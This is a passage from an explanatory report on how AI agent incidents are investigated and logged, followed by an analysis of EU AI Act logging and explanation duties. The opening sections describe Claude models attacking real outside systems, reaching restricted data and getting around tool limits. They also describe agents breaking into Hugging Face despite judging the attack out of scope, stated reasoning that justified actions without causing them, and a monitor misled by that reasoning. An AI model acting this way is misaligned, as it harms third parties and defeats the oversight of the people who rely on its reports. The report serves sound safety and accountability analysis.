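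The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, but did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request. It also left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These omissions are reasonable, but they prevent outsiders from checking most of Anthropic's account. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

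### Is the chain of thought a reliable record?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An investigator who relied on the reasoning text would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

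Those models are long out of date, and a model can easily leave a hint out of its reasoning because it can use the hint without working anything out. An agent on a long task, however, has to keep track of its plans, and writing them down helps. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were often remarkably open in their reasoning. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR also searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. Chain of thought therefore seems to be a fairly good record of what those agents were trying to do.

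A transcript can be a much worse guide to why a model thought an action was acceptable than to what the model did. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic re-examined incidents in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had said that the models apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation, because the models repeatedly said so in their chains of thought. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

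Anthropic changed its mind partly because of counterfactual tests, in which it edited the evidence the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts.

| Model | Stated reasoning | What the new runs showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment is a simulation | Clearer signs of reality made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
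| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |
| Internal research model | The target is real after all, so stop | In most of the new runs, it carried on attacking |

Weakening Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation did not make it attack less often, although it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm. The stated belief was therefore probably more of a justification than a cause. Opus 4.7's stated reasoning explained its behaviour better, because new information about authorisation did change what it did. The third model stopped in the original run but in only a minority of runs overall, so the original transcript alone would have given a misleadingly good impression.

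Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 its tool results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

Chain of thought may become less useful as models improve. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has found that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

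### Questioning the model afterwards

An investigator can paste an old transcript into the same model and ask it to explain its actions, but the model has no memory of the run beyond the transcript. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent that the system had reset to an earlier state found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Still, the model is in a better position than an outsider. When it reads the transcript again, it repeats its original calculations, apart from rounding differences, so its answer could in principle draw on the same activations. But experiments from 2025 gave mixed results on how well models can describe those activations.

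- In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of activations estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.
- In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.
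- In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT models to make choices, for example between homes, using random weights for each attribute. The training examples never stated the weights, but the models could report them moderately well, and practice made their reports more accurate.

The first model probably repeated a textbook explanation because its training data contained many of them. An agent that has to explain a refused loan might do the same, because its training data also contained many plausible reasons for refusing loans.

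Mythos 5's later answers were also unreliable. It only sometimes admitted that its actions could have had real consequences, and it was more willing to do so when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The internal research model was more willing to admit that its reasoning had been biased. An investigator should therefore ask the same question many times, in different wordings and with different supposed audiences, and report how much the answers vary. The answers can also suggest what to change in a counterfactual test. In the loan example, if the first agent says that it would have confirmed the income had it seen a date of birth, the tester can add one and run the agent again.

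### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

Investigators first have to find the right transcript. In July, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One person working nonstop, at a minute per transcript, would need more than 900 years to look at them all.

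Anthropic therefore searched in two stages. A scan that used little compute looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about one time in 16, and the known cases may be easier to find than unknown ones. A better test would be to plant a few hundred realistic incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic could also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag.

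A search also finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. The police tip involved neither, because the test was supposed to use real web pages. To catch it, a monitor would have to distinguish a murder tip form from a newsletter sign-up.

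A model's chain of thought can mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. Showing a second monitor only the actions and results would at least prevent the reasoning from misleading it.

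Complete logs are also a privacy risk. An agent that handles email or loan applications copies people's messages, incomes and addresses into its transcript, and they can leak from any copy of the log. Even test logs can contain outsiders' data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face posted private database records on the same message board that METR's evidence came from.

Removing names from logs before anyone searches them would protect people, but it can also remove the explanation for an incident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because it had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. If a program had replaced the two names with "Company A" and "Company B", the investigators would not have known why the model confused them. The same problem would arise with the two J. Silvas. It would be safer to replace each name with the same code wherever it occurs, so that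 investigators can still see when two names match, and to keep the key separately for the few cases that need a full investigation.

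## The European AI Act: what must be logged and what must be explained

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to record about their agents. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice for companies whose AI systems it classes as high-risk. They will have to log events and keep the logs for at least six months, and the organisations that use the systems will often have to explain individual decisions to the people affected. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of these duties don't apply yet.

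### Which systems count as high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that must pass an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

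A program that filters job applications or scores borrowers falls under Annex III, and one that grades knee X-rays would normally fall under Annex I as a medical device. Cars are mostly outside the Act because they have their own safety laws, which are due to include similar requirements.

A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as a program that ranks job applicants, don't qualify.

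### What the logs must record

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the legal text. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
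- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation

All three are about supervising the system, and explaining a decision to the person it affected is not among them.

The Act gives a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These logs must contain:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system checked
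- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Suppose a police camera wrongly matches a passer-by with a wanted man. The log will contain the passer-by's picture and the names of the officers who confirmed the match. It need not contain the similarity score or the threshold for a match, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the match was strong or barely met the threshold. If the system instead fails to recognise the wanted man, the Act's minimum logging requirements don't require anyone to keep his picture.

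Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs "under their control" for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (quoted in the guide to records by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, 2025). Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. If an employer's recruitment software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only logs, leaving the employer with none to keep.

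### The right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if:

- the deployer based a decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure)
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

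The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. That roughly matches the first of the Harvard group's three questions, about the main factors, but Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals or comparisons with similar cases.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection law provides it for fully automated decisions, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling confirmed. So Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision using a system's output, for example when a recruiter reads only the applications that a program ranked highest.

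### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems must log events (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
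| Providers and deployers must keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers must explain decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below | No such right |

As of December 2026, the Act doesn't yet oblige anyone to log events or keep logs. Whether it already requires explanations is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, which covers explanations, is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. A manual on the website of Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the same date before the Omnibus.

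However, a deployer has two arguments that it owes no explanation yet. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Second, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. The Act defines "operator" to include deployers, so a literal reading exempts deployers of those systems from Article 86 as well as from the logging rules. Against both arguments, lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 along with the other rules but didn't. A court may have to settle the question.

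*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that once one unit of a system has been lawfully sold, the exemption for existing systems also covers later units of the same type and model. A recruitment program first sold in 2025 could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely, although most software changes often enough that its provider would eventually have to ask whether a change was significant enough to end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

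### The standards that are meant to fill in the detail

Article 12 leaves it to technical standards to define which events are relevant, how precise the times must be and what an entry should contain. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

Two logging standards are in preparation. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical groundwork, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still refers to the final draft of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

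In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European standards committee CEN, the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. The right-hand column applies them to a recruitment program.

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In recruitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | A recruiter asks for a ranking and receives it |
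| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system wasn't built for, gradual changes in the model's performance | The share of women on the shortlist drops sharply |
| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | A recruiter restores an applicant whom the program had rejected |

Under the draft, logs "can" include inputs, outputs, decisions and the state of the model, which would make a good decision record. The mandatory contents are narrower. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, their severity, what the system did to recover, times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user IDs. These would help an engineer trace a crash. But a program that rejects an applicant for a bad reason may be working as designed, in which case there would be no error to log.

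The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so an authority can at least see what the provider decided to leave out. According to the draft's introduction, however, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Shen and colleagues listed this problem as unsolved in 2023.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An applicant who was turned down wants to know why, which is a different question.

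One rule in this draft could help her. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so the rule could cover discrimination in hiring. Losing a job opportunity may or may not count as irreversible, and a provider that wants to store less will probably say it doesn't.

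CEN plans to publish the European draft on 30 May 2027 and its version of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later, which leaves companies about six months before the first deadline. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to make the development of these standards more transparent. Her request matters for explanations because much of what companies store will depend on the standards.

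### How the Act compares with the four requirements

| Requirement from 2017 | What the Act requires | What it doesn't expressly require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the terms | Documentation of the system's general logic; an explanation of a decision's main elements | A list of human-readable terms, or a system that uses them |
| Supply examples | Suitable training data, with documented labelling where relevant | Labelled examples of the terms an explanation will use |
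| Store data from each decision | Logs of relevant events, for at least six months | The full input and intermediate values of every decision |
| Keep the means to test | Technical documentation, for ten years | A working copy of each version, or the ability to replay a decision |

The Act seems to require only that events be logged, and to leave the rest of the decision record to the companies. But some of its provisions could require more in practice.

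Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A court could hold that, for a hiring system, this means keeping the application and the score. Article 13 requires instructions that help deployers interpret the output and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information that explains that output. Under Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights can ask for technical testing of a system if the documents don't show whether someone broke the law. This is the closest the Act comes to the fourth requirement, but the testers may find only the system's current version.

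Article 86 could have the largest indirect effect on record-keeping. A deployer that can't name the main elements of a decision is in breach, however good its event logs are, so it has a reason to keep more than the minimum. The strength of that reason depends on what counts as a main element. "The program ranked you below the cut-off" describes the system's role but not what lowered the ranking. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on logging and on deployers' duties, but doesn't require any on Article 86.

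### A job applicant who asks after eight months

Suppose a company buys a new recruitment program in 2028, so all the rules apply. The program scores 400 applications, and a recruiter reads the 40 that score 64 or more. One applicant scores 61 and receives a rejection on 10 January 2029. On 10 September she learns that a less qualified friend got an interview, and she asks why she was rejected.

| Item | Must it still exist on 10 September? |
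| --- | --- |
| Event log of the ranking | Not under the six-month minimum, which ended on 10 July |
| Her application | The AI Act doesn't require it |
| Her score and the cut-off | Only if they were in a log that the company had to keep for longer |
| The version that scored her | The Act doesn't require a working copy |
| Technical documentation | Yes, but the provider keeps it for the authorities, not for her |

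She still has a right to an explanation, because Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting one. The company may therefore owe her an explanation it can no longer give. It could describe the program in general terms, such as by saying that it considers qualifications, experience and continuity of employment. The Harvard group did not accept this kind of description as an explanation, since it would be the same for all 400 applicants.

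If the company had kept her application and the version of the program that scored it, it could remove the 14-month gap in her employment and run the program again. If the score rose from 61 to 66, that would show the gap was decisive, and she might have a discrimination claim if she had spent those months on maternity leave. Without both the application and the program, neither she nor the company can find out whether the gap was decisive.

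If the program was on the market before December 2027 and hasn't changed much since, the company could argue that it owes her nothing under the Act. Data protection law may not help her either if a recruiter took a real part in the decision.

### Storing less or explaining more

European data protection law generally allows companies to keep personal data only while they need it. The Omnibus restates that this law still applies alongside the AI Act, and the six-month minimum for logs does not apply if data protection law requires a shorter period. A company that deletes applications early can therefore present the deletion as respect for privacy, even if it also removes evidence.

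A company can pursue both aims, because data protection law lets it keep data that it needs for legal claims. The recruitment company could move applications and scores into a restricted archive after the hiring round, replace names with codes, and delete everything once the deadline for claims has passed. It would have to justify how long it keeps the data, and a breach of the archive would expose people who never got the job. But data protection law is also meant to help people find out why a company rejected them, which they may be unable to do without these records.

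According to VDE's summary of the international draft, outsiders may read logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. An applicant would struggle to guarantee all this, and the logs may contain other people's data. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but not to the logs. She can request her own personal data under data protection law, or turn to an equality body, which can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system.

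Sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, is the hardest case. Data protection law restricts its use, but the new Article 4a allows it in exceptional cases for detecting and correcting bias. Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament and the member states raised the threshold from "necessary", in the Commission's proposal, to "strictly necessary". The main conditions are:

- other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work
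- the company limits reuse, controls access and uses measures such as replacing names with codes
- it doesn't pass the data to anyone else
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- it records why it needed the data

American lenders mostly can't ask about race and have to estimate it from names and addresses, so the Act's permission is a more direct way to obtain the examples that Doshi-Velez and Kortz wanted. But the permission is for finding bias in a system, not for explaining one decision, and the deletion rule may remove the examples before anyone disputes a result. If someone asks in 2029 whether the program had used postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity, the provider may have to collect the data again. Keeping the test's method and overall results, without personal data, would at least show what the provider had checked.

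### Too heavy or too weak?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the requirements without changing their substance. Banks, however, welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

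EU lawmakers accept that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but they blame late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know the deadline, but if the standards are late again, they will have to comply without them.

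This is not a very strong argument against logging in particular. At a generous one megabyte each, 10,000 job applications with their scores take up only 10 gigabytes. The international draft does warn that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down, but most of the expense is likely to come from securing the records, controlling access and documenting everything, which is harder for a small company than for a bank.

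Others think the duties are too weak. An essay from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, doubts that Article 86 will have much practical effect, because it is limited to high-risk systems and remains in the shadow of the equivalent right in data protection law. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that without guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants deployers to:

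- explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- disclose which data they used and how it led to the outcome
- give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain
- provide enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to an authority

The job applicant would benefit most if the company had to explain rejections without being asked, because it would explain hers in January, while it still had her application, her score and the program. This rule would also create the most work, since the company would have to explain all 360 rejections instead of the few that people question. A rule requiring less work would have the company keep its records until the time limit for legal claims has passed and explain decisions on request. Neither rule would specify what to store, so meeting BEUC's demand for detail would still depend on providers building systems that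 can supply it.

### Four years in California

Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. The data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customise the system for that employer. Previously, employers had to keep ordinary employment records for two years.

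A Californian employer would therefore still have the applicant's file and score after eight months, and would have to keep them for another three years and four months. A company that recruits in both places might lawfully delete the European applicant's file while still having to keep the Californian's.

The Californian rule is meant to preserve evidence of possible discrimination, and doesn't itself require the employer to give an applicant reasons. It also covers data but not a working copy of the program. If the vendor had replaced the version that scored her, her lawyer would know she had received 61 points but might be unable to test whether the gap in her employment had made the difference.
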